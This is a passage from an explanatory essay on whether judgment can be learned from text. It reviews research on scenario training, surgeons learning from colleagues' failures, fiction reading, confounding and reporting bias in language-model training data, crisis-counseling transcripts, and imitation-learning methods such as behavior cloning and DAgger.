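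Police forces are already adopting scenario-based training while evidence on its effects is still limited. According to ShadowBox's *Case Studies*, California has certified a 24-hour online ShadowBox course with 16 scenarios, which more than 70,000 officers can take toward their required annual training. Niskanen Center's *Re-Thinking Police De-Escalation Training* (2026) says that evaluations of de-escalation training have begun to accumulate only in the past five years.

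### Colleagues' failures

Unlike students in these courses, people at work also hear about cases that nobody has chosen or explained for them. KC, Staats and Gino (2013) looked for signs that people learn from such cases in *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*. They studied 71 heart surgeons in Massachusetts who were taking up a new bypass operation, performed while the heart keeps beating. The data covered 6,516 operations over ten years. An operation counted as a failure if the patient died in the hospital, as about 3 percent did.

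They estimated how a surgeon's record and the records of other surgeons at the same hospital were related to the next patient's risk. Leaving out the adjustments for the patient's health, the surgeon, the hospital and the date, the estimate was

log odds of death = 0.171 × own earlier failures − 0.0073 × own earlier successes − 0.035 × colleagues' failures − 0.0002 × colleagues' successes

Each earlier death among a surgeon's own patients was associated with about 19 percent higher odds that the surgeon's next patient would die, while each death among colleagues' patients was associated with about 3.5 percent lower odds. Colleagues' successes made no measurable difference. KC et al.'s explanation is that people tend to blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's failures on what those people did, so they look for a lesson only when someone else fails.

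This would be encouraging for learning from text, which contains many accounts of other people's failures, but the evidence is shaky. The estimated effect of colleagues' failures meets only a lenient threshold for statistical significance (*p* < 0.10). A hospital that has lost several patients may also change its aftercare or turn away the riskiest cases, which would improve every surgeon's results even if none of them had learned anything. KC and colleagues adjusted for recorded risks but acknowledge that they could not rule out changes in unrecorded ones. They also don't know what the surgeons saw or heard of one another's cases. Because of data problems, journals have since retracted several other papers that Gino co-authored, and Many Co-Authors lists who handled the data in her joint papers. The surgeon study uses hospital records rather than her experiments, but another team needs to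 repeat it.

Two further results are interesting if the main one holds. Failures at other hospitals had no detectable effect, so whatever helped was local. Surgeons who had lost patients themselves also benefited more from colleagues' failures, while for those who had lost none, the estimated effect was close to zero. People may need some failures of their own before they can make use of someone else's.

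### Novels and other minds

Fiction is the most common way to read about situations one has never been in. In 2013 Kidd and Castano reported that people who had just read a few pages of literary fiction were better at recognizing emotions from photographs of eyes than people who had read popular fiction, nonfiction or nothing. Panero and colleagues (2016) and Camerer and colleagues (2018) could not replicate this with larger groups. Kidd and Castano attributed the 2016 failure to differences in method.

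Dodell-Feder and Tamir (2018) combined 14 studies and found that reading fiction slightly improved performance on tests of social understanding. Wimmer, Currie and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive effects and correlates of reading fiction*, combined 70 experiments and found an average benefit of 0.14 standard deviations across all the mental abilities tested. At that size, a randomly chosen fiction reader would outscore a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The benefit was larger when the comparison group read nothing, so some of it may come from reading of any kind. *Cognitive effects of reading fiction*, a summary of the project, reports effects only for empathy and for working out what others think or feel, and notes that the experiments are not a rigorous test of lasting change.

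An hour with a short story is also a poor proxy for years of reading. People who read a lot of fiction do score better on such tests, but perceptive people may enjoy novels more. Fiction is also limited as a source of judgment because the author decides what happens after a character speaks. A novel in which blunt honesty heals a grieving woman reflects what its author found believable or moving, whether or not anyone has tried it. Developers have still used stories to train models, for reasons that have little to do with recorded outcomes.

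### What carries over and what does not

People seem to learn cues and categories from accounts fairly easily. A new nurse can read about an early sign of infection and look for it the next day, and an officer can learn in an afternoon that a person who runs may be afraid. People probably also learn from warnings about what has gone wrong for others, though the evidence from surgeons is weak.

Timing and delivery are harder to learn from text. A written scenario stops at the decision point, so the trainee never has to notice when a decision is needed. It also lists the options, so the trainee doesn't have to find the words. A manager trained this way might know that he should ask the bereaved employee what she wants, but still ask too early, or in a tone that makes her think he has already decided. A chatbot is in a somewhat better position, since it communicates only in text and has read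 a great deal of it. But it still has to judge when to stop asking questions and give advice, and in a real conversation that point isn't marked.

The trials above focused on choices and behavior, so it is less clear whether readers learn how confident to be. A ShadowBox trainee finds out how often he agrees with the panel, and could become more confident as he agrees more often. That confidence would be justified only to the extent that the panel is right, and the Marines saw answers from only three experts.

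The learners in all these studies also had their own experience to draw on. The surgeons were fully qualified, and most of the Marines had served overseas. Experience sometimes misled them. In pilot studies, many participants assumed that an "expert" would put security first, because their superiors had, so Klein and Borders had to explain beforehand that these experts were skilled at winning cooperation. But experience mostly helps readers, because they can relate an account to something they remember. A manager who reads that grieving people sometimes want to be treated normally can think of someone he knew who did. Even the Army lieutenants, most of whom had served less than a year, had been dealing with other people all their lives. A language model has to get the meaning of a sentence like the one about grief from other sentences. Experiments on people can't show how much is lost that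 way, because every human reader has social experience.

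## What written text reveals about actions and their results

A language model has only sentences to learn from, but many of those sentences report what people did and what came of it. Training penalizes the model for predicting such reports badly. For a document of *n* tokens the penalty, or loss, is

loss = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

Each term is the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token, given everything before it. With natural logarithms, a token the model gave a 50 percent chance adds 0.69 to the loss, and one it gave a 1 percent chance adds 4.6.

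Suppose a manager asks a forum whether to go ahead with a bereaved employee's performance review, and posts an update three months later. A language model can predict most of the words in the update from grammar and common phrasing. But where the update describes how the employee reacted to the review, the model can lower its loss only by estimating what tends to follow such an action in such a situation. It needs similar estimates to predict the second half of a case report or a short story.

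The model's average loss is lowest when its probabilities match how often texts of that kind continue each way. A perfect predictor would therefore give the correct probability that a manager who writes a thread like this one reports that the employee resigned, and would raise it by the right amount if she was already missing deadlines before the funeral. We could not necessarily infer from these probabilities how often such employees actually resign, or what would have happened if the same managers had waited.

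Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model must infer what an author believes and wants to predict text well, because this affects what the author writes next. To demonstrate this, Andreas generated an encyclopedia of 10,000 short articles by imaginary authors. Some authors believed one set of facts, some believed another, and some believed both, even where the two sets contradicted each other. No article was labeled with its author's type. Andreas trained a small network to predict the next statement in an article. Halfway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98 percent accuracy.

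A model trained on real text can presumably distinguish a counselor's case notes from an angry employee's post. But training rewards it only for predicting how each text continues, not for working out which writer is right about bereaved people.

### When the records favor the wrong action

Even honest and complete records can mislead a predictor. Suppose that what matters most in the manager's case is whether the employee trusts him, and that half of all such pairs have high trust. Managers raise the missed work directly in 80 percent of high-trust pairs, since they feel able to, but in only 20 percent of low-trust pairs. With invented success rates, 1,000 pairs might look like this:

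| | Raised the work directly | Postponed it |
|---|---|---|
| High trust (500 pairs) | 400 pairs, 320 went well (80%) | 100 pairs, 90 went well (90%) |
| Low trust (500 pairs) | 100 pairs, 30 went well (30%) | 400 pairs, 160 went well (40%) |
| All pairs | 500 pairs, 350 went well (70%) | 500 pairs, 250 went well (50%) |

Whether trust is high or low, postponed conversations go well ten percentage points more often than direct ones. But someone who reads all the records without knowing about trust will find that direct conversations went well 70 percent of the time and postponed ones only 50 percent. Trust is a confounder, a factor that affects both which action people take and how things turn out.

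Next-word prediction teaches a model P(good | direct), the share of good results among managers who in fact were direct. The manager needs P(good | do(direct)), the chance of a good result if he is direct regardless of what usually leads managers to be direct. The "do" notation comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who studies causation. The two quantities average over the same success rates but weight them differently:

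P(good | direct) = 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70%

P(good | do(direct)) = 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%

The first line uses the shares of high and low trust among managers who were direct as weights, and the second uses the shares among all managers. For postponing, the same calculations give 50 percent and 65 percent. A model that learned these records perfectly would therefore recommend the worse option, and more records of the same kind would only increase its confidence in that recommendation.

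The error vanishes if the accounts state the level of trust. The model then learns 80 against 90 percent for high trust and 30 against 40 percent for low trust, and favors postponing in both cases. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that, in general, observing an action and choosing it lead to the same prediction once the confounder is known. If the manager hasn't mentioned trust, the model can ask him or weight the two cases by how common they are, as in the second formula. Real accounts often contain hints about trust, such as a remark that the employee came to the manager's wedding. But a model would need hints about every factor that affects both the choice and the result, and the writer may not have noticed some of these factors.

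Learning from records of experts' choices can make the problem worse. Ortega and colleagues describe a game with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that learns from the expert's choices without learning what the expert knew will predict a prize whichever box is opened, although a player without that knowledge wins only half the time. The same flaw causes errors when a model copies the expert's actions. Similarly, a perceptive manager may raise the missed work only with people who seem able to bear it, and never write down what he noticed about them. His record would then make directness look safer than it would be for someone less perceptive.

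Language models do make this kind of mistake. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, asked GPT-4o mini to play a shopper who sees a product at a given price. When they raised the price, the simulated shopper reported having paid more last time and assumed that competing products cost more. Those guesses are reasonable for prices in real stores, but they ruin an experiment meant to change only the price. Real survey participants bought less as prices rose, while the simulated shoppers bought more at first and less only at higher prices.

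Adding details about the shopper helped up to a point, then made the results worse. In one example, simulated customers who knew the competitor's price bought Coca-Cola if and only if it cost no more than that, which real shoppers don't do. Telling the model that the survey had set the price at random worked better. This reduced the average error for every model tested, by 1 to over 60 percent, and from 0.53 to 0.40 for GPT-4o mini. "What happens if I raise the missed deadlines?" is ambiguous in the same way, so a manager might get a better answer by asking what would happen if a coin toss decided whether to raise them. However, Gui and Toubia tested only purchases, mostly with models that are now old.

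Some text also reports what happened when researchers assigned actions at random. These reports give a model more than associations, which alone cannot answer questions about interventions, according to a theorem cited in *RAudit* (2026). Gui and Toubia mention a study by Hewitt and colleagues in which GPT-4's predictions for 70 American experiments correlated with the observed effects at 0.85, although GPT-4 overestimated their size. So models can learn a good deal about cause and effect in human behavior from reading.

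But adding experimental data alone may not be enough. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) describes models trained on artificial worlds in which, as in the manager's case, the raw correlation has the opposite sign from the true effect. As the share of experimental data rose from zero to 100 percent, accuracy about the direction of the effect went from 0.5 to 0.4, with no steady trend in between. These worlds are much simpler than the internet and contain no explanations of the data, so the result may not carry over. There is also less experimental data to add for questions like the manager's, because few researchers are likely to have randomly assigned managers to confront bereaved people.

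### What people leave out

The table assumed that every case gets recorded, but people mostly write about what is worth telling. Researchers call this reporting bias. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) gives the example of breathing, which happens all the time but hardly ever appears in print. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) notes that the news mentions plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, although motorcycle crashes may be more common. According to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), reporting bias makes likely events rarer in text than in life and unlikely events more common, which may be one reason models have had trouble telling likely events from unlikely ones.

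For advice, it matters whether the bias affects all the options equally. In the example, the true success rates are 65 percent for postponing and 55 percent for being direct. If people were ten times as likely to post about a review that went badly, good results would make up about 16 percent of the posts about postponed reviews and 11 percent of those about direct ones. A model trained on these posts would greatly underestimate both success rates but still rank the options correctly. The ranking becomes unreliable when one option's failures make better stories and so get posted more often. A boss who brought up missed deadlines at the graveside would be discussed at length, but one who tactfully said nothing and left an employee worrying about her job for a month probably would not.

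Larger models can correct for some of this reporting bias. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked models for the typical colors of objects, which writers seldom state. Earlier work had found that small models exaggerate the bias, but in this study very large models overcame certain forms of it. Colors are a favorable case because the color of grass affects many other things that people write, while a review that went fine and was forgotten affects very little.

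Written accounts also often leave out what happened later. Most people who ask a forum for advice have no reason to come back, and those who do may come back because something dramatic happened. An account of a review also usually comes from only one person. The employee may not know that her manager asked to move the review and was refused, and the manager may not know that she spent the following weekend applying for other jobs.

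Narrators also know the ending when they write the beginning. Someone whose review went badly may start with "My boss ambushed me", while someone whose review went well may start with "My manager and I sat down". A model can get a low loss by predicting the ending from such wording, without learning anything that would help before the event. A manager who asks for advice before a review doesn't yet know how it will go, so his message contains no such clues.

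Tone and silence are even harder to find in text. When a manager writes "I told her gently", he is giving his own judgment of how he sounded. He probably won't mention that she waited four seconds before saying "that's fine", though the pause might be the best evidence that it wasn't. These omissions matter mainly for advice about speaking to someone face to face.

### Crisis counseling by text message

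Some of these problems disappear when the conversation takes place in text. Althoff, Clark and Leskovec (2016), in *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations*, studied 80,885 conversations between people in crisis and 408 volunteer counselors at a text-message service. The transcripts record both sides word for word, without hindsight. Afterwards the service asked each texter, "How are you feeling now? Better, same, or worse?" The answer is an immediate reaction, although Althoff and colleagues call it an outcome. Only 19.2 percent of the conversations include an answer.

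One study compared the 40 counselors whose texters most often felt better with the 40 whose texters did so least often, out of 113 counselors with more than 15 rated conversations of reasonable length. When a texter first described the problem, the more successful counselors checked their understanding in 12.6 percent of replies, against 4.1 percent for the others. The more successful counselors also wrote longer replies, used fewer stock phrases, identified the main problem faster, and spent more of the conversation on what to do about it. Their language differed more between conversations that were going well and ones that were going badly, perhaps because they noticed the difference and adapted.

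Some counselors may have done better simply because they had easier texters. Althoff and colleagues found that the two groups handled similar problems, worked similar shifts and both took the next person in the queue about 60 percent of the time. But the successful counselors' texters gave slightly longer first descriptions, and conversations that began with longer descriptions tended to go better anyway. Some counselors had as few as 16 ratings, so a few must also have ended up in the wrong group by chance.

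The transcripts show that a positive reply can be misleading about whether a conversation helped. Texters' language became more positive at the end even when they later answered that they felt the same or worse. Althoff and colleagues attribute this to politeness, since people thank a counselor for listening whether or not it helped. A program that used the counselor's messages to predict whether the texter felt better scored 0.65 with the first 80 percent of the conversation and 0.72 with all of it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers attribute the increase to closing phrases that reveal the outcome, such as "I'm glad you feel better", and they left the last fifth of the conversation out of their detailed analysis.

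Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020), in *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies*, dealt with confounding more thoroughly. They used conversations by 4,861 counselors at Crisis Text Line, an American service of this kind, and asked whether the service would do better by sending more texters to counselors with certain habits. They identified two ways in which the records mislead:

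- Counselors who work at different times get different texters. The service assigns texters more or less at random within a shift, so Zhang and colleagues compared only counselors who had worked the same shift.
- Texters influence how counselors write. A counselor says "you're welcome" because somebody said thank you, and sounds cheerful because the texter is easy to talk to. So they measured each counselor's habits in even-numbered conversations and the results in odd-numbered ones, with different texters.

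Several familiar correlations shrank or disappeared. Cheerful language went with better ratings in the raw data, but largely because some texters were easier to help. Long conversations had seemed to prevent texters from dropping out, but dropping out itself makes a conversation shorter. Writing longer messages and echoing the texter's words still predicted better ratings after the corrections. A program that used a handful of such habits to predict which of two counselors on the same shift would get the better ratings was right 56.6 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

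These corrections are imperfect because the service moves clear cases of suicidal thinking to the front of the queue. They also show only that counselors with a certain habit do better, and the habit may not be the reason. Zhang and colleagues point out that long messages may just be a sign of eloquence, in which case telling everyone to write more would achieve nothing. The findings on echoing also conflict. In Althoff and colleagues' data, the more successful counselors' replies to the texter's opening description resembled it less than other counselors' replies did. Both findings may be right, since the two studies looked at different points in the conversation and asked texters different questions, but echoing has not yet been shown to be a valid cue worth teaching.

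Missing ratings limit both studies. At Crisis Text Line, 29 percent of conversations have a rating, and 87 percent of those ratings are positive. Depending on how texters felt about the unrated conversations, the share of all conversations that they found helpful could be anywhere from 25 to 96 percent. Silence during a conversation is just as hard to interpret. Texters stopped answering in 28 percent of conversations, perhaps sometimes because the counselor had said the wrong thing and sometimes because their phone battery had run out.

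A language model trained on the raw transcripts would have none of these safeguards. It would learn that cheerful counselors have grateful texters, because this helps it predict the next word. Correcting for that would require data on which conversations belonged to the same counselor and who was working which shift, and the transcripts don't contain this information.

### Learning how to find out

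A model that has learned how people find answers may not need to know the right answer in advance. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested whether a learner could learn to experiment just from records of someone else's experiments.

In the simplest test, a program was given five variables that affected one another in unknown ways. It could set each variable in turn and see how the others changed, and then it had to raise one of them as high as possible. It had learned only by imitating an expert that did this well. In its training records, variable D never affected variable E, even indirectly, but in the test E depended mainly on D. The program discovered this from its own trials and scored close to the maximum, so it had learned more than a list of known causes and effects.

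They also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only on next-word prediction. The model had to find out by experiment whether color, shape or texture made an object the right one to pick. The prompt included four worked examples, in which the answer was always one of the same two features. Chinchilla could solve cases in which the answer was the third feature, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

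These successes depend on conditions that advice meets only in part. The records have to include an expert's interventions and their results, and for harder tasks they also need explanations. The learner also has to be able to intervene in a new case, since watching alone was not enough in the five-variable test. A chatbot can't intervene in the employee's life, but it can ask the manager how well he and the employee get on, which was the information missing from the records in the trust example. It can also suggest a small step, such as asking her whether she would like to discuss work at the review or leave it for later. But it can't hold the review, see how she takes it, and then try postponing it instead, whereas the program in the five-variable test could test each variable and see exact results immediately.

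Explanations can help or mislead a learner. In another experiment, Lampinen and colleagues trained programs on confounded data, in which the right object always stood out in color, shape and texture, so the data could not show which feature mattered. Programs that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape, and those that had learned explanations about texture chose by texture. A good explanation can therefore help a learner when the data are confounded. But the data could not have corrected a wrong explanation, and much of what people write about grief at work explains confounded experience. Lampinen and colleagues expect that models which also learn by acting will generally develop more robust strategies.

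### Whether there is a formal limit

A recent theorem sounds as if it might settle the question against text. In August 2026, Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, proved an upper bound on how often any system can work out what a speaker means from the words alone. Let *M* be the intended meaning, *U* the utterance and *N* the number of possible meanings, which must be more than two. The probability *p* of a correct guess then satisfies

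*p* ≤ 1 − [H(*M* | *U*) − h(*p*)] / log₂(*N* − 1)

Here H(*M* | *U*) is the uncertainty, in bits, about the meaning after reading the utterance, and h(*p*) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. Suppose the manager asks the employee how she is and she says "I'm fine", which could mean any of four things with equal probability. The remaining uncertainty is 2 bits, and the formula gives a ceiling of 25 percent. Cheng and Cotterell split this uncertainty into a part that remains even when the context is known and a part that the context would remove. They assume the second part is usually larger, because people generally understand each other.

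The theorem assumes a narrow model of communication. One speaker produces one utterance, speaker and listener share the same context, and the listener can't ask what the speaker meant. "Context" includes everything except the current utterance, including earlier messages in the same conversation. In one of the paper's experiments, language models saw single lines of Chinese television subtitles and had to guess which pronoun the speaker meant, which the speaker had often left out. The highest possible accuracy was estimated at about 93 percent. The models scored below that and did little better than a simple rule, which got 85 percent by repeating the pronoun if the line had one and guessing "I" otherwise.

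The theorem applies to social judgment, but it doesn't show that a model has to learn from consequences. It limits what any system can conclude from the utterance alone, whatever its training. A person who read "I'm fine" with no context would face the same limit as a model, and so would a model trained on the outcomes of a million performance reviews. If the manager's message leaves open whether the employee trusts him, better training won't settle the question, but a longer message or a follow-up question, which the theorem doesn't cover, might.

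In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a very intelligent octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate the messages of two people on separate islands. When one of them is attacked by a bear and asks how to fight it off with some sticks, the octopus doesn't know what to say, because it has never seen a bear or a stick. In *The Singleton Fallacy*, Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021) agree that an octopus that had read only those two people's messages would fail, but suggest that it might say something sensible about bears if it had also been reading the world's internet traffic for 20 years. They argue that people store their experience and knowledge in language, so learning from language is a way of learning about the world. They also argue that what speakers mean must affect what they write, since otherwise nobody could communicate, and a model can learn those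 effects.

Sahlgren and Carlsson concede that such a model can't act outside text and has no goals of its own, and they hold that "understanding" covers many abilities, of which a model may have some and lack others. They seem to be right on the general point, since models can now give detailed and mostly correct advice about many things they have never seen. But bears are an easier subject than bereaved employees, because thousands of people have written about what bears do when someone shouts at them, and a bear's behavior doesn't depend on whether it trusts the writer. Sahlgren and Carlsson's argument covers only what leaves a trace in writing. If an employee quietly looks for another job after a review and tells her manager that she is moving for family reasons, the only written record of the outcome may be a polite letter of resignation.

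## Copying good judgment from examples

A developer can find out what skilled people say in performance reviews and train a model to say the same, even without knowing how most of those reviews turned out. The skilled people may have learned from consequences, so a model that copies them might pick up what they learned without getting feedback from consequences itself.

The simplest form of imitation training is behavior cloning, which has three steps:

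1. Collect situations along with an expert's response to each.
2. Adjust the model until it gives those responses a high probability.
3. Put the model in the expert's place.

Suppose the bereaved employee writes to a counseling service, and a developer has thousands of the service's past conversations. Let *x* be everything that a client and a counselor have written up to some point, *a* the counselor's next reply, and π(*a* | *x*) the probability that the model assigns to that reply. Training looks for the model with the lowest

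loss = Σ log [1 / π(*a* | *x*)]

where the sum runs over every counselor's reply in every conversation. This is the loss from next-word prediction, counted only on the counselors' words. As *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, fine-tuning a language model on examples is closely related to behavior cloning, because both learn from expert demonstrations without a reward. The sum has no term for how the client fared, so a counselor's worst reply counts as much as her best unless the developer removes it.

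### How errors compound

Copying differs from ordinary prediction because a model's reply changes what the client writes next, whereas a weather forecast doesn't change the weather. One bad reply can lead to a conversation unlike those the model learned from, where it is more likely to give another bad reply. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) analyzes this problem.

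To see how much harm this can do, let *T* be the number of replies in a conversation and *e* the model's average error rate per reply, measured on the counselors' own conversations. A bad reply counts as 1 and a good one as 0.

- Until its first mistake, the model is in the same conversation that the counselor would have had. The chance that the first mistake comes at reply *t* is therefore at most *e*ₜ, the model's error rate at that point.
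- After the first mistake, the training examples may be no help. In the worst case every remaining reply is bad, so the mistake costs at most *T*.
- The expected cost is then at most *T* × (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*_T). The error rates average *e*, so they add up to *Te*, and the total is *T*²*e*.

For 20 replies and an error rate of 1 percent, the bound is 20² × 0.01 = 4 bad replies. If errors did not compound, we would expect 20 × 0.01 = 0.2. The total reaches 4 only if all the mistakes come at the first reply, which would then go wrong 20 percent of the time, and each one ruins the whole conversation. If the mistakes are spread evenly and each one ruins the rest of the conversation, the total is 0.01 × (20 + 19 + … + 1) = 2.1, about ten times as many as without compounding.

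Suppose the model's reply to the employee is that at least her father had a long life, and she answers "ok". Skilled counselors rarely say such things, so their transcripts contain few examples of how to recover, and the transcripts of better counselors contain even fewer. But real conversations are probably more forgiving than the bound, which describes the worst case for any task. Clients often say what was wrong with a reply, and a language model is trained on many apologies before any counseling transcripts.

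### Asking the expert again

The expert can supply the missing examples. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a method called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The model learns from the expert's conversations and then conducts some of its own. The expert reads these and writes what she would have replied at each point. The developer adds her answers to the training data, retrains the model on all of it, and repeats the process. A counselor would then see the conversation in which the employee said "ok", and the model would learn how she would repair it.

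If a model trained this way has an error rate of *e* in its own conversations, the extra loss is at most *uTe*, where *u* is the most loss that one mistake can add if the expert takes over right after it. If a counselor can always make up for a bad reply within two turns, *u* is about 2, and the bound for 20 replies falls from 4 to 0.4. If some remarks permanently lose the client's trust, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the guarantee is no better than before. DAgger outperformed earlier methods when Ross and colleagues tested it on a racing game and Super Mario Bros.

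DAgger gives the model more of the counselor's judgments, but not the results of acting on them. The counselor sees how the employee reacted to the model's remark, which she could not have learned from her own transcripts. But nobody sends the reply she suggests, so she can't see how the employee would have taken it. If she wrongly believes that short answers mean a client wants to be left alone, the model will learn to apply that belief in more situations. The method also requires people to talk to a model that still makes mistakes, although the counselor can take some of the turns herself in early rounds.

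A later analysis is more optimistic about plain copying. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, compare the value of what the expert achieves with the value of what the copy achieves. For a model trained with the loss above, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

gap ≤ 8*R* × log(2|Π| / δ) / *n*

Here *R* is the most a whole conversation can be worth, *n* is the number of expert conversations, and |Π| is the number of candidate models training chooses from. *T* does not appear in the formula because Foster and colleagues bound the chance that the model departs from the expert anywhere in the conversation, whereas the older argument multiplies an error rate per reply by the number of replies. Longer conversations offer more chances to go wrong, but in effect they also contain more to learn from. If every reply can be worth up to 1, *R* equals *T*,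 and the gap grows in proportion to *T* instead of *T*².

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The same network has to handle every turn, as it does in language models.
- The expert has to respond the same way whenever the situation is the same, which counselors don't. Without this assumption, halving the gap can take four times as many conversations instead of twice as many.
- One of the candidate models has to behave exactly like the expert.

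Under these assumptions, Foster and colleagues show that asking the expert again, as DAgger does, brings no general improvement. They still think its practical benefits are likely real and that the theory is too coarse to explain them. For counseling, the most doubtful assumption is that some candidate model behaves exactly like the expert. If a counselor's replies depend on something not in the transcript, no model that sees only the transcript can match her.

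### When the counselor knows more than the model

Suppose the counselor repeatedly asks about the client's safety because the client's file mentions a suicide attempt some years ago. The model sees only the messages, but it can still predict the counselor quite well by learning that one safety question usually follows another. In its own conversations, a single stray safety question may then lead it to keep questioning someone about their safety when they are only tired.

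de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe this kind of failure with a car. A network learns to drive by copying a human, and its camera image includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. This predicts the human's braking almost perfectly, but on the road the light never comes on, because the network is waiting for it before it brakes. An identical network that can't see the dashboard has to learn from the pedestrians in front of the car, and drives well.

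More information can therefore make a copy worse, and testing its predictions on new examples won't reveal the problem. De Haan and colleagues cite a study by Wang and others that trained two networks to drive in a realistic video game. The network that was also given the car's recent path was better at predicting expert driving it had not trained on. But when it drove, it covered only about half the distance the other did and had nearly twice as many collisions, though the collision counts varied a lot. Similarly, a counseling model given more information could do better on unseen transcripts but worse with clients.

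They propose two ways to find out what the expert was responding to. A developer can ask the expert about well-chosen situations, such as one where the brake light is on but the road is clear. If no expert is available, the developer can let the model act on each hypothesis and keep the one that leads to the best results, which is a form of consequence feedback. The problem remained seven years later. According to the robotics paper *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), each known case has needed either its own fix or expensive questioning of the expert during training. In one such case, a policy learns to repeat its own previous action, as the counseling model does.

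All of this evidence comes from cars, games and robots, and language models may be less vulnerable. In an Alignment Forum discussion, *causal confusion as an argument against the scaling*, one participant points out that people also learn most of their science from books and papers rather than from experiments. A language model has surely read that braking turns on brake lights, but it is much less likely to have read why a particular counselor kept asking about safety.

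A model can also mistake its own words for evidence, much as the copy in the prize-and-frog game expected a prize in whichever box it opened. Ortega and colleagues show that the confusion carries over from one action to the next. Suppose that half of the clients who write "I'm so tired of all this" have attempted suicide before, and that counselors, who know the files, ask about suicide with 90 percent of them and 10 percent of the others. The copy doesn't know the file, so it asks half the time. Once the question is in the transcript, the model continues as if a counselor had written it:

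P(earlier attempt | question) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 90%

The true probability is still 50 percent, because the model's choice did not depend on the file. The model may now refer to an earlier crisis that the client never mentioned.

To illustrate this, they simulated an expert choosing repeatedly among five options, one of which gave a reward more often than the rest. An imitator that treated its own choices as evidence about which option was best settled on a wrong one in two of the three published runs. An imitator that treated its choices as interventions had mostly settled on the best option by the end of all three. Three short runs prove little, but their results match the mathematical prediction.

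The error is small when the client's replies reveal what the model doesn't know. For example, if she answers that nothing like that has ever happened, the model can recover. The error is large when her replies are ambiguous and the model doesn't ask. More transcripts don't help, because the counselors in all of them had read the files. Ortega and colleagues propose a solution similar to DAgger, in which an expert who knows the hidden fact says what she would have done at each point in the model's own conversation. They add that if a model's output ends up in its later training data, retraining will only confirm its mistakes.

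### Copies that beat their source

The copies so far have all been worse than the expert, but a copy can also be better. Lewis Goldberg (not the Goldberg who studied whether therapists improve) showed this in *Man versus Model of Man* (1970). In his data, 29 clinical psychologists had used 11 scores from a personality test to rate how likely each of 861 patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, he fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores to predict their ratings. The formulas used no information about which patients really were psychotic.

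Goldberg then compared the psychologists' and the formulas' ratings with the patients' diagnoses. Eighty-six percent of the psychologists were less accurate than the formulas that copied them. When he fitted the formulas to a seventh of the patients and tested them on the rest, the formulas were still more accurate 79 percent of the time.

| Source of the ratings | Correlation with the diagnosis |
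|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Typical copy of one psychologist | 0.31 |
| Copy of the 29 psychologists' average | 0.33 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Best psychologist | 0.39 |
| Best copy of one psychologist | 0.43 |
| Simple formula based on diagnosed cases | 0.44 |

The copies are more accurate than the people they imitate because people are inconsistent. A tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same profile differently on another day, while a formula always gives it the same rating. Kahneman and Klein call this the bootstrapping effect and cite a large meta-analysis by Karelaia and Hogarth (2008) that strongly supports it.

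An equation in Goldberg's paper shows what copying can and can't fix. Leaving out a small term for insights that a weighted sum misses,

psychologist's accuracy ≈ *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ

copy's accuracy = *G* × *R*ₑ

*R*ₑ is the accuracy of the best possible weights, *G* is how closely the psychologist's weighting agrees with them, and *R*ₛ is how consistently the psychologist applies that weighting. For the typical psychologist, *R*ₑ was 0.46, *G* was 0.68 and *R*ₛ was 0.77. Their product is 0.24, and the omitted term raises it to 0.28. The copy applies its weights with perfect consistency, which removes the factor of 0.77 and gives 0.31. But its *G* is the same, so if psychologists put too much weight on some scores, the copy does too.

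Correcting the weights requires knowing the right answers. The best copy did almost as well as the formula based on diagnosed cases, but Goldberg found no reliable way to identify it without the diagnoses. A developer choosing which counselors to imitate has the same problem. The diagnoses were presumably also clinicians' opinions, so even the formula based on them may have been good at predicting experts' opinions rather than how patients would fare.

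### Averaging over many people

Language models usually copy many people at once, which can have a similar effect. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict the next move in chess games between people rated below a certain level. They then had the models play at different temperatures, which determine how often a model picks something other than its most probable move. At a temperature near zero, where a model almost always picks its most probable move, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not play better than those players.

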